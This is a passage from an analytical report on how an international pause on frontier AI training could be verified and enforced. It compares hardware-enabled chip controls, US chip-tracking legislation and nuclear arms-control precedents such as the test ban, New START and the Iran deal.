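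The effect depends on whether regulators apply the limit of one gigabyte per second to a whole pod or to each chip. If a pod of 128 chips shares one gigabyte per second, exchanging the two terabytes of corrections for a trillion-weight model takes 33 minutes per training step, and ordinary training would be too slow to be practical. If each chip has its own gigabyte per second and carries part of the data, the exchange takes 16 seconds.

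Newer training methods weaken even the stricter bandwidth limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite Google DeepMind research that cut the bandwidth needed for large-scale training by a factor of about 100 with similar results. With that reduction, the 33 minutes would shrink to 20 seconds. Al Ramiah and colleagues call the long-term value of bandwidth limits increasingly questionable and would use them only alongside measures that track total computing. Ansari found no published analysis of which limit would prevent frontier training without restricting legitimate scientific computing.

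### Approved models and programmable modules

A chip could also be built to run only approved models. The treaty agency would sign the weights of each approved model, and the chip would check the signature before loading them. The chip would also have to check repeatedly that the weights in its memory had not changed, because someone could load an approved model and then train it further.

Model locking, a related method, controls where a new model can run. The chips encrypt the weights during training, and only authorised chips can decrypt them. A developer could train and test a model but not release it until an oversight body supplied the key. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that this would not stop the developer from misusing the model internally. Model locking is therefore better suited to controlling the spread of models than to enforcing a pause.

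Petrie and colleagues have proposed an approach called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), in which a programmable module could perform most of these functions. A sealed enclosure would hold the AI chip and a second processor, which would monitor every instruction and all data going in or out. This processor could count FLOP, record fingerprints of the training data, enforce licences, and prove to a foreign inspector, without revealing the model, that a run had followed the rules. If someone broke into the enclosure, the module would erase its keys and could permanently disable the chip.

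The processor's design would be public, so any government could examine it. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks spread across a chip, but a single successful attack would defeat it. Passing all data through the second processor might also slow the chip down, and Ansari found no published work on how much. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible but expect that early versions may have to compromise on security.

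### Which mechanisms are ready

Ansari reviewed the published proposals and sorted them into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring, six for verification and seven for enforcement. Each has a rating on a four-point scale, and some have two ratings because their basic version is closer to use than their secure one. The table lists the main examples and separates mechanisms that need changes to a chip or its software from those that don't.

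| Rating | Meaning | No change to the chip | Built into the chip or its software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | products or working prototypes exist | inspections, export controls, cloud companies' records, basic power monitoring | none |
| Near-term | needs engineering but no basic research | chip registries, customer checks, bandwidth limits in network equipment | location checks by software, remote checks that use existing security features |
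| Requires R&D | plausible, but no working prototype | none | FLOP counters, off-switches, enforced licences, FlexHEGs, proof of training |
| Speculative | a concept with no clear path to a device | none | bandwidth limits in chips, training that several governments must approve cryptographically |

A treaty could begin without locks built into chips. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are also the least mature, naming FLOP counters, proof of training and hardware off-switches. This is true of the locks, but Ansari also rates inspections, power monitoring, chip registries and supply chain controls as well suited to a treaty, and basic versions of these exist or need only engineering. Locks would continue to enforce the treaty without inspectors, and might allow checks on a site's work without revealing its secrets.

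The "Pause Button" paper by Al Ramiah and colleagues is more hopeful, and argues that credible mechanisms already exist and that firmware updates could bring offline licensing to existing chips within a year. Ansari puts hardware-enforced licensing in the R&D category. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as ready, because Al Ramiah and colleagues themselves rate the firmware version's resistance to tampering as low. Such a licence might be enough for a government regulating its own companies, but not for one relying on a rival's compliance. Al Ramiah and colleagues are also inconsistent about how easy licensing would be to introduce. In their summary table they call for updates to chips already in use, but in the text they say that manufacturers would have to include the feature in future generations.

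A third assessment, *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025), rates the readiness of inspections and shipment tracking as "high". It rates hardware-enforced limits and hardware-based location tracking as "low", which means that not even functional prototypes exist. The location-tracking rating now looks too pessimistic for commercial use. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that developers have demonstrated delay-based checks on H100s, and Nvidia sells chips that its own software can locate. Neither fact shows that the checks would withstand a state's attempts to defeat them.

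### Existing chips and new ones

A treaty could use a lock in its first years only if the lock works with chips already in service. The lead times below combine estimates from Ansari and from Al Ramiah and colleagues.

| Lock | Chips in service | New chips |
|---|---|---|
| Location check | software, on chips with suitable security features; near-term | tamper-resistant version still needs research |
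| Offline licence | firmware, perhaps within a year, but easy to attack | 18 months to 4 years to develop |
| Bandwidth limit | different cables and network settings, under a year | several years |
| Model lock | would need added secure hardware | 1 to 5 years |
| FLOP cap or FlexHEG | possibly an attached module, after several years of research | several years |

Ansari cites an estimate that, after a new chip is developed, it would take another four years before enough of the chips in use had the mechanism. If work began in January 2027, widespread use would come between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Requiring such features is possible because chipmaking is concentrated in a few companies, which Ansari expects to last until about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions or 2036 on optimistic ones. A treaty could speed up adoption by making owners retire old chips early, but this would be expensive.

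The H100 has a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment, that can keep a program secret from the computer's owner and produce signed evidence of what ran. When Ansari wrote in April 2026, this mode did not work across several chips at once. It could therefore support checks of small jobs but not of a frontier training run, which uses thousands of chips. Nvidia had indicated that a later generation would remove this restriction.

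### When the owner is the attacker

A treaty lock would have to stop a chip's owner from breaking a rule, even though the owner can open the device and study it for months. Ordinary chip security is meant to protect the owner's data from outsiders. RAND notes that the H100's security features do not protect the chip itself from physical attack.

Ansari distinguishes three levels of attacker. Companies trying to avoid a rule would mostly look for software flaws, and existing methods such as signed firmware can make this difficult. Well-funded private groups might also learn a chip's keys by measuring its power use, or disturb its voltage so that a licence check fails. States have specialised laboratories that can alter individual circuits.

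Ansari considers laboratory attacks hard to scale because altering thousands of chips one by one would be economically implausible. This is reassuring if the compute threshold is high, since a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP within a year takes about 32,000 H100s. But 100 altered chips could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under eight months, and a government might consider it worthwhile to alter that many.

A design flaw is a larger danger because the same attack works on every chip with that design. Researchers have repeatedly found ways into SGX, a protected area that Intel built into its processors to keep sensitive programs safe. A state could also add a hidden weakness during design or manufacture. China makes its own AI processors, so American inspectors would have to make sure the locks on Huawei's chips were genuine, and China would have the same concern about Nvidia's.

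The usual proposal is to make tampering detectable rather than impossible, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with seals on nuclear equipment. Opening a chip's enclosure would leave signs and erase the chip's keys, and inspectors would compare the chips at a site with the registry. They could also cut open a random sample. If a government had altered 1 percent of the chips at a large site, a sample of 300 would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it had altered 100 out of 100,000, inspectors would need a sample of almost 3,000 for the same chance. Destroying that many H100s would cost about $90 million at mid-2025 prices, so inspectors would need a way to examine them intact. Locks would reduce the need for physical access but not remove it, because inspectors would still have to check for tampering.

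Ansari found no sign that anyone had manufactured either Petrie's security blocks or a FlexHEG, or tested one against physical attack, though classified work may be further along. Transistor counts can show that a lock would fit on a chip, and a prototype would show how much it slowed the chip down. Finding out how long the lock would resist a government laboratory would require giving finished chips and full design documents to independent teams and paying them to break in. A successful attack would show engineers what to fix. Failure by every team would be less conclusive, because a government could spend more money and time on an attack.

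The ratings by Ansari and by Barnett and colleagues are judgments, based on literature reviews, of how far each mechanism has been developed. A mechanism could rise on either scale by becoming a commercial product, without becoming any harder for a state to defeat.

### Chip tracking in American law

Legislators have taken up location checks before any of the other mechanisms, to stop chip smuggling to China. Members of the US Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. A revised July text, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025), would have allowed several methods, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, certificates from American companies that control the chips, and pings from a landmark server. An August amendment text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have given the Commerce Department a year to require location verification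 on advanced chips before export, using technology feasible at the time of enactment.

The chip industry has opposed built-in controls. In August 2025 Nvidia said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). It argued that hackers could exploit such features. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements of the Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". A House committee approved the bill that month by 42 votes to 0, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

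Nvidia's engineers may have been less doubtful in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that the company's representatives had said of the technical requirements, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account.

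On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software is free (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026) and estimates chips' location partly from communication delays (EconoTimes, *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, 2026). Nvidia also plans physical checks after delivery but has disclosed no penalties for customers who fail to comply (TechRadar, *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*). The software covers more than 100,000 chips, which would be about 0.5 percent of the frontier AI chips that Epoch AI counts worldwide.

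A few days later, congressional leaders agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, according to unnamed people familiar with the negotiations quoted by Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the bill, as it has done every year for half a century. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. A company might therefore be able to comply through inventory checks, without adding any feature to the chip.

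The act would not allow anyone to disable a chip found in the wrong country. Foster plans to propose that power next year, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Under his bill, operators of advanced processors would need a licence, and each chip would have to verify it before going online. This would resemble the licensing scheme that treaty researchers have described, except that only the American government would issue licences.

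American law could bring location checks into wide commercial use and reveal practical problems before a treaty relied on the checks. But the act would cover far less than a treaty would need to. It applies to chips sent abroad, while most of the large AI sites in Epoch AI's survey are in the United States. It also doesn't cover chips that China makes for itself.

### Surveillance and shutdown by a rival

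China has already treated tracking features as a security threat. In July 2025, after American lawmakers called for such features, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company sold in China. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors.

Some locks could reveal far more than others. A location check shows the server roughly where a chip is and whether it is connected. Over time, these checks could also reveal how many chips a country has and when the country moves them. A FlexHEG would have access to every instruction and all the data, so its owner would have to trust that the module passed on only what the treaty allowed. Public designs would help, but only if the owner could confirm that the finished module matched them. Ansari also cites warnings that governments could use chip registries and monitoring against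 their own citizens, or to protect large AI companies from competitors.

Remote disabling raises a more serious objection, because most countries import their AI chips, and if only the US government could renew the licences, it could use that dependence to coerce them. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable and rates remote disabling as speculative on political grounds, although the technology needs only R&D. The International Atomic Energy Agency is not a precedent, since it works with the consent of its members and cannot switch off their reactors. Petrie and colleagues concede that fully automatic enforcement on the chip is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty.

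They propose that licences require approval from all, or a majority, of a defined set of governments. Under a majority rule, as with an off-switch shared among several states, no single government could stop the chips by refusing to sign. But a group of allies could still shut down a rival's chips by refusing together.

Nobody has built such a licensing system, and its designers would have to decide what happens when a government doesn't respond to a renewal request. If the licence lapses, a cyberattack on a few signing offices could shut down AI services around the world. If it renews automatically, a government that breaks the treaty can keep its chips running by delaying the decision.

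## What arms-control history shows about inspection and enforcement

Drafters of pause treaties borrow heavily from nuclear arms control, where rival governments had to decide how many inspectors to admit, what to let them see, and what to do about violators. Scher and colleagues cite precedents for most articles of their draft. The main cases are the 1963 test ban, the START treaties on long-range missiles, inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the 2015 Iran deal and the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

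### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain suspended nuclear testing and began negotiating a permanent ban. Scientists from both sides had just agreed that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003), a history with declassified documents. But instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

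The Americans at first wanted about 20 visits a year, enough to inspect a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory. By April 1963 they were asking for seven and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was offering three, according to a letter from President Kennedy and the British prime minister in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). The table shows what each number of visits would have achieved if there were 100 unidentified tremors a year and inspectors chose among them at random and always recognised a test.

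| Inspections a year | Chance of catching a single secret test | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 percent | 27 percent |
| 7 | 7 percent | 53 percent |
| 20 | 20 percent | 90 percent |

Good intelligence about where to look would raise all these figures. No calculation could show how high the chance of detection had to be, because that depended on how much risk of being caught would deter the Soviet Union. Kennedy was willing to consider six inspections, or even five, if the two sides could agree on procedures. But Khrushchev wanted to settle the number before the procedures, and the Western governments wanted the reverse.

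Khrushchev's main worry about inspections was espionage. In July 1962 the American ambassador reported that Khrushchev was "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Khrushchev later wrote that inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. In *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, Kennedy (1963) offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, as long as inspectors could confirm that they had reached the right place. Khrushchev had grounds for suspicion, since Kennedy's predecessor, Eisenhower, had valued inspections partly as a way to get "qualified observers" into Soviet society.

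American secrecy also did damage. In January 1959 the United States announced new data showing that far more earthquakes resembled nuclear tests than the scientists had thought. The Soviets challenged the figures and were right. A US Air Force unit had overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but its work was so highly classified that the error did not become known for years.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. It ended atmospheric testing by the three signatories, a major gain for public health, but underground testing became routine and weapons development continued. A pause treaty could end in a similar compromise, banning the large training runs that are easiest to detect but allowing post-training on small clusters. Governments could sign such a treaty sooner than a comprehensive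 one, but it might not cover the most important work.

The argument over verification continued even after instruments improved. By 2003 they could detect nuclear tests above one kiloton with high probability, yet the United States had not ratified the comprehensive test ban it signed in 1996. As a candidate, George W. Bush had attacked the ban as impossible to verify or enforce.

### Counting missiles

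Inspections worked better when the inspectors had something simple to count. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, entered into force in February 2011 and limited each side to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Its inspection rules grew out of START I, signed in 1991, according to NTI's *New START Treaty*. The two governments kept a database of the numbers, types and locations of their weapons and notified each other of changes, according to the Congressional Research Service. Each missile and bomber kept the same identifier from production to dismantlement, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *new start overview*.

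New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites that held only non-deployed ones, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). START I had allowed 28, but each New START inspection covered more, as the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* explains. At a missile base, inspectors chose one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. The host could cover the warheads to hide their design, as long as inspectors could still count them, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

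If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles, ten random checks would have had a 65 percent chance of finding at least one of those missiles. That may be enough for missiles, because a violation would have to involve many of them to be militarily useful. A violation of a low compute threshold, however, can use well under 1 percent of a large site's yearly capacity. Inspectors can see how many warheads a missile carries, but they can't tell from a chip's serial number what the chip is calculating. The START methods therefore suit a chip registry much better than they suit checks on how owners use their chips.

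Some states will grant inspectors little access. Under the 1987 agreement on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors outside former missile factories could weigh and scan departing vehicles but could not enter the factories or the trucks. Scher and colleagues think that similar monitoring around a data centre would give some clues, but not enough assurance.

New START ended for political reasons. Russia stopped admitting inspectors and exchanging data in 2023, though both Russia and the United States said they still observed the treaty's limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had proposed keeping its main provisions for another year, but President Trump gave no formal response. He wanted a treaty that included China, which refuses to negotiate because it has an estimated 600 warheads while Russia and the United States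 have about 4,000 each, according to Reuters' *'New Start' nuclear treaty expires, removing key constraints on Russia and US*. Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there was still no arms control between Russia and the United States. An AI treaty led by the United States and China could face the same problem if a third country became a serious developer.

### Nuclear material and undeclared sites

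START inspectors counted weapons that each side openly owned. The IAEA has to confirm that a country's civilian nuclear material is not feeding a secret weapons programme. Its basic method is material accounting, in which inspectors compare an operator's records with their own measurements:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If the result is larger than measurement error can explain, the operator has to account for it. The method should work even better for chips. Uranium is often a powder or gas, and some of it sticks to pipes, whereas chips are whole objects that inspectors can count exactly. But as with the START methods, a correct count would not show what the chips were doing.

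Inspectors also cannot find undeclared sites through accounting. To find these sites, the IAEA relies heavily on outside help. Wasil and colleagues note that it uses satellite images to check states' reports and plan inspections. Intelligence from member states helped it pursue Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment and led it to demand a special inspection over North Korea's undeclared plutonium. In 1997 the agency approved a model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material and interview operators, but it applies only in countries that accept it.

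North Korea's case is evidence against the idea that detection leads to enforcement. The country refused a special inspection in 1993, later left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Other governments had thirteen years of warning before the test, and the UN Security Council responded to it with sanctions.

### The Iran deal

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran designed it around breakout time, the time Iran would need to produce enough material for one bomb. They aimed to lengthen this from an estimated two or three months to about a year. Iran agreed to remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 percent, far below weapons grade. In return, it got relief from most UN sanctions on its nuclear programme.

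The United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal in May 2018, while IAEA inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping within the deal's limits. American critics objected that the main limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran began exceeding the limits in 2019. In June 2025 Israel bombed many of Iran's nuclear facilities, and the United States bombed Iranian sites nine days later, partly to disable the enrichment plant at Fordow.

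A long breakout time gives other governments time to respond to a violation, but it does not keep the strongest party in the agreement. Article XV of the draft by Scher and colleagues is meant to make leaving safer. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, either move its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad under the control of the treaty's Executive Council or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this goes beyond the withdrawal rules they readily found in earlier treaties. It is hard to imagine either the United States or China complying. A government that left to resume training would need those chips, and the council would initially have only those two countries as members.

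### Two readings of the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, five recognised nuclear powers kept their weapons, and the other members promised not to acquire any. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) distinguishes treaties like this, which block access to a technology, from those like New START, which cap quantities. The writer Sebastian Mallaby has called for an AI equivalent of the NPT.

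The Washington Free Beacon argues that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a poor record. Four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since it began. The Free Beacon says most American allies refrained because they expected the United States to defend them, and that the treaty did not deter Pakistan or North Korea. South Koreans now overwhelmingly favour developing nuclear weapons, as doubts about American protection grow.

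Defenders of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can point out that there are nine nuclear powers today, whereas in March 1963 Kennedy feared there would be 15, 20 or 25 in the 1970s. Of the four that the treaty does not recognize as nuclear-weapon states, India, Israel and Pakistan never joined it, so North Korea is the only country to have joined and then built a bomb.

Neither argument isolates the treaty's effect. A forecast is weak evidence of what would have happened without the treaty, especially when it comes from a president arguing for a test ban. Countries that wanted the bomb stayed out, as one would expect. Alliances and inspections may also have worked together, because a country has less need of a bomb if it trusts its ally and less reason to fear a neighbour's bomb if it can see the neighbour's inspection reports.

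The NPT also required less of the leading powers than a pause would. It mostly required countries without nuclear weapons to remain without them, while a pause treaty would require the United States and China to stop work already under way. The NPT is a closer precedent for the other countries in a pause. The Free Beacon argues that the United States cannot offer the guarantees that an AI version of the NPT would need. Access to chips and existing models might partly replace those guarantees for smaller countries, but neither would reassure China about American intentions.

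### Why more assurance can make agreement harder

The test-ban talks are the starting point for Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*. Mark Daley, a professor at Western University in Canada, argues that attempts to solve one verification problem can worsen another:

1. A government asks for detailed records or access, to be sure that its rival is complying.
2. The rival fears what these will reveal and restricts them.
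3. The restrictions leave doubts about compliance.
4. Opponents of the treaty use the doubts to demand a stricter standard, which would require still more access.

Better AI tools can speed this up. Software that detects a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from records that look harmless. A government that hands over records today therefore has to consider what its rival's software will find in them years later.

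Daley's argument draws on the work of political scientists. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because access that proves compliance can also expose weaknesses to attack. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast missile silos, which are easy to recognise from outside, with fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification describes the political use of doubt. Opponents of a complete test ban argued that the Soviet Union could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but how practical it was depended on geology and construction, and each side of the debate emphasised the assumptions that suited it.

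Daley tests the argument on a rule requiring the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size before it starts. To check compliance, monitors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise computing power and which sites do military work.

Suppose the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, which a site with 100,000 H100s could reach in about 23 days. Quarterly reports of each site's training total would reveal little about its research, but a developer could complete a secret run and copy the model before the next report. Reports every two days would leave about three weeks to react, but roughly 180 reports a year from each site would be enough to show when a laboratory starts and stops its experiments and perhaps how often its equipment fails. An opponent of the treaty could still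 object that a run might have been split across five sites, each reporting a fifth of the total. Ruling that out would require network records from all five sites, one of which might belong to the army.

The covers on New START warheads show that the cycle is not inevitable, because they let inspectors count the warheads without seeing their design. Daley calls this filterability, meaning that the inspected government should be able to confirm that inspectors learned only whether it was complying. He considers it unproven for large AI sites facing a hostile state. The IAEA's rules give weaker protection because they let inspectors learn secrets and then oblige them to keep those secrets, with criminal penalties for staff who leak them.

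A declaration rule restricts developers less than a ban, but inspections under it may expose more secrets. It allows large training runs to continue, so inspectors have to tell declared runs from undeclared ones. Under a ban, inspecting a site that has to stay switched off reveals almost nothing.

Daley suggests that both countries test monitoring equipment together before they take positions, to measure how much it misses and how much sensitive information it reveals. The earthquake error of 1959 supports this advice. Similar work by a group of scientific experts for the 1996 test ban took two decades. Daley's argument assumes that both governments want warning of each other's progress. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the leader would have little reason to join.

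### Responses to violators and non-members

Detecting a violation is useful only if other governments then act. The table lists the responses in the draft by Scher and colleagues, roughly from mildest to harshest.

| Response | What it involves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Diplomacy | the accused state acknowledges a concern within 36 hours and explains within five days | training can continue meanwhile |
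| Orders from the Executive Council | extra monitoring or surrender of chips | the United States or China may block a finding against itself |
| Sanctions | limits on trade, assets and visas | slow, and costly for those who impose them |
| Export denial | no AI chips or chipmaking machines for non-members | little effect on chips already there or made at home |
| Sabotage and seizure | cyberattacks on a project, or seizure of its chips | may cause only a delay |
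| Force | strikes on data centres | retaliation and war |

The draft treaty calls sabotage, seizure and force "Protective Actions" and allows them only as a last resort, when there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Scher and colleagues spell this out because they think a clear threat deters better than an implied one. They add that states will act in self-defence whatever a treaty allows.

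The draft's enforcement precedents are less encouraging than they may appear. In 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, reportedly an American and Israeli operation, destroyed many Iranian centrifuges, but Iran still had a large enough programme to bargain over in 2015. In 1998 bombers struck Iraq after it obstructed weapons inspectors. Both countries were much weaker than their attackers, and none of the draft's precedents involves an attack on a nuclear power. A serious violation of a pause treaty would most likely come from the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons.

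Under the draft, members should not retaliate against a measured Protective Action. A government whose data centres had been attacked would decide for itself whether the attack was measured, and a non-member would not have agreed to the rule. A state may also act first and have the Executive Council review its decision afterwards, so faulty intelligence could start a war before the review.

The danger increases as breakout time shrinks. Sanctions usually take months to have much effect, so if a violator could finish training in 23 days, other governments would have to use force quickly or accept the result. The draft lets them skip the milder measures in an emergency, and with a breakout time this short, any large violation could qualify as an emergency.

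Daley proposes penalties that a government could apply sooner and withdraw more easily, such as tighter inspection or loss of access to the other country's market. These are more credible than a threat to bomb between the United States and China, though a government that expected a decisive advantage from breaking the treaty might accept the penalties.

Under the draft treaty, non-members could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, but could still rent monitored chips in member countries. Scher and colleagues would consider ending non-members' access to these chips and to AI models if necessary. They hope that the right to own chips will attract countries to the treaty.

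France and China refused to sign the 1963 test ban. From the mid-1960s France carried out 50 tests in the atmosphere, and by 1980 China had carried out 23. Kennedy had told his negotiator to ask Khrushchev about joint action against China's nuclear programme, but Khrushchev was unresponsive. The test ban could survive two holdouts because their tests produced far less fallout than testing by all the nuclear powers would have. A pause treaty might not survive even one holdout able to train a dangerous model. But its members would control most of the supply of advanced chips, which would let them put pressure on holdouts in a way the test-ban powers could not.

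### How chips and models differ from weapons

Chips have many civilian uses, so limits on them affect far more people than dismantling a missile does. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank, argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that arms control's methods of counting and capping weapons do not fit it. This objection is stronger against limits on how people use AI than against limits on chips and factories, which inspectors can count.

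Software is also easy to copy, so seizing a data centre achieves much less once training has finished. By contrast, other governments could still hope to remove or destroy Iran's uranium after it was enriched.

Finally, private companies hold most of the technology, whereas missile bases belonged to the governments that signed the treaties. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) warn in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can write rules. A government would need domestic laws to make companies admit inspectors, and the companies would have trade secrets to protect. Some private businesses are already inspected continuously. American meat producers, for example, may not slaughter animals unless a federal inspector is on site, but requiring companies to admit inspectors from a rival country would be much harder.

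### How much weight the cases can bear

A few cases are enough to show that hostile governments can admit each other's inspectors, agree on what to hide from them, and accept imperfect detection. The cases also show ways a treaty can fail that its designers might overlook, such as secret data that nobody can correct or one party leaving while the other is complying.

Past arms-control treaties cannot show how likely a pause treaty is to succeed. If three of five comparable treaties had failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent, even if the five were a random sample. Past treaties are not a random sample, and they differ in what they limited and who took part. The American think tank CNAS (2022) finds a similarly mixed record for weapons bans more widely. The ban on blinding lasers has worked remarkably well so far, while attempts to limit submarine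 warfare and the bombing of cities failed.

Some explanations recur across the cases, which makes them more credible. Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that domestic politics that punish compromise, new technologies and competition among more than two countries undid nuclear arms control. Domestic opposition hampered the test ban and ended American participation in the Iran deal, and China's growing arsenal helped end New START. But governments made, or came close to making, all of these agreements. The many that never reached serious negotiation left few records, so the history probably makes inspection between rivals look more achievable than it is.

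## How the instruments substitute for and depend on one another

No single instrument can enforce a pause. For example, satellites miss small sites, and sales records don't show where chips go after delivery. Treaty drafters therefore combine instruments, and the weaker one is, the more they have to rely on the others. The table's detection sizes and lead times are based on estimates by Koopmanschap and Barten, Scher and Thiergart, Ansari and others. The last three columns are rough judgments.

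| Instrument | What it stops | Smallest violation it catches | Time to deploy | Intrusiveness | Cost to lawful AI use | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on training | declared runs above the limit | none without other instruments | weeks to months | low | no stronger models | easy |
| Research ban | better algorithms | unknown; depends on informants | months for the law, longer for checks | high | much AI research | easy in law, slow to rebuild teams |
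| Satellites and electricity data | large hidden sites | about 10,000 H100s, if nobody conceals them | available now | low | none | easy |
| Chip tracking | growth of the hidden stock | about 10,000 chips a year, at 99.9 percent accuracy | months | moderate | low | easy |
| Production halt | all growth of the stock | any new chip from a known factory | weeks to months | moderate, at factories | high, and rising each year | slow |
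| Monitored sites | forbidden use of declared chips | one missing server; misuse is harder to detect | under a year for cameras, longer for sensors | high | low to moderate | fairly easy |
| Switching chips off | all use | about 100 chips at a site of 10,000 | weeks | low | very high | days |
| Hardware locks | use without permission | one chip, until somebody breaks the lock | a year for weak versions, into the 2030s for secure ones | depends on the design | low to moderate | easy, unless the lock destroys the chip |
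| Inference-only chips | new capacity for training | a chip of the wrong design, if sampled | no published schedule | low | slower prompts, less scientific computing | slow |

If chips keep running so that people can use AI, inspectors have to find out what the chips are doing, and they may learn the owner's secrets. A power meter is enough to confirm that chips are off. Governments that lack the trust or equipment for closer inspection can therefore protect their secrets by shutting the chips off, but they lose the AI services those chips would provide.

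### What one instrument can do for another

A lower training limit gives a larger safety margin but requires inspectors to find smaller clusters. Suppose the parties want at least a year to find a hidden cluster before it completes a forbidden run. At 50 percent utilisation, the largest cluster they can afford to miss is:

chips = training limit ÷ (5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10⁷ s)

| Training limit | Largest cluster inspectors can miss | Main ways to find a larger one |
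|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 63,000 H100s | satellites and electricity data |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 6,300 H100s | sales records, and perhaps satellites |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 630 H100s | sales records and informants |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 63 H100s | informants |

If satellites reliably found every site above 10,000 H100s and nothing smaller, they could support a limit of about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP on their own. If algorithms improve threefold each year, a treaty limit that starts at 10²⁷ FLOP and is lowered to match would fall below that level in about 20 months. The parties would then need good chip records, so they would have to start compiling them when the treaty began.

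A production halt would let inspectors eventually finish the search for hidden chips, because the number of hidden chips could only fall. Without a halt, if 10,000 chips went missing each year, they would add up to 100,000 after ten years, however well inspectors searched the old stock. Accurate tracking achieves nearly the same result as a halt at far lower cost. A treaty could also use the two in sequence, halting production until inspectors had arrived and set up a registry.

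Hardware locks could eventually replace some inspectors. Scher and colleagues would start by giving inspectors continual physical access to chips while engineers develop tamper-resistant locks. The locks' finer control would then allow more uses of the chips with fewer inspections, though someone would still have to check the locks for tampering.

Consolidation reduces the number of inspectors needed, but lets whoever controls a few sites control most of a country's AI. Good locks would reduce the need for consolidation, because more chips could stay where they are. A country that fears seizure of its data centres therefore has a particular reason to invest in locks.

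### Control of training, post-training and inference

The right combination also depends on which models exist when the pause begins. Barnett and colleagues treat restricting training, restricting post-training and restricting inference as separate abilities, and describe five plans that would halt dangerous AI work to some extent. The last column below follows from how each plan works.

| Plan | Main method | What governments would have to control |
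|---|---|---|
| Last-minute Wake-up | emergency shutdown after serious harm, then worldwide monitoring of chips | training, plus post-training and inference if existing models are dangerous |
| Chip Production Moratorium | no new AI chips | factories; a shortage of chips then limits all three activities |
| *A Narrow Path* | licences, compute limits and bans on capabilities such as self-improvement | training, changes to existing models and some uses |
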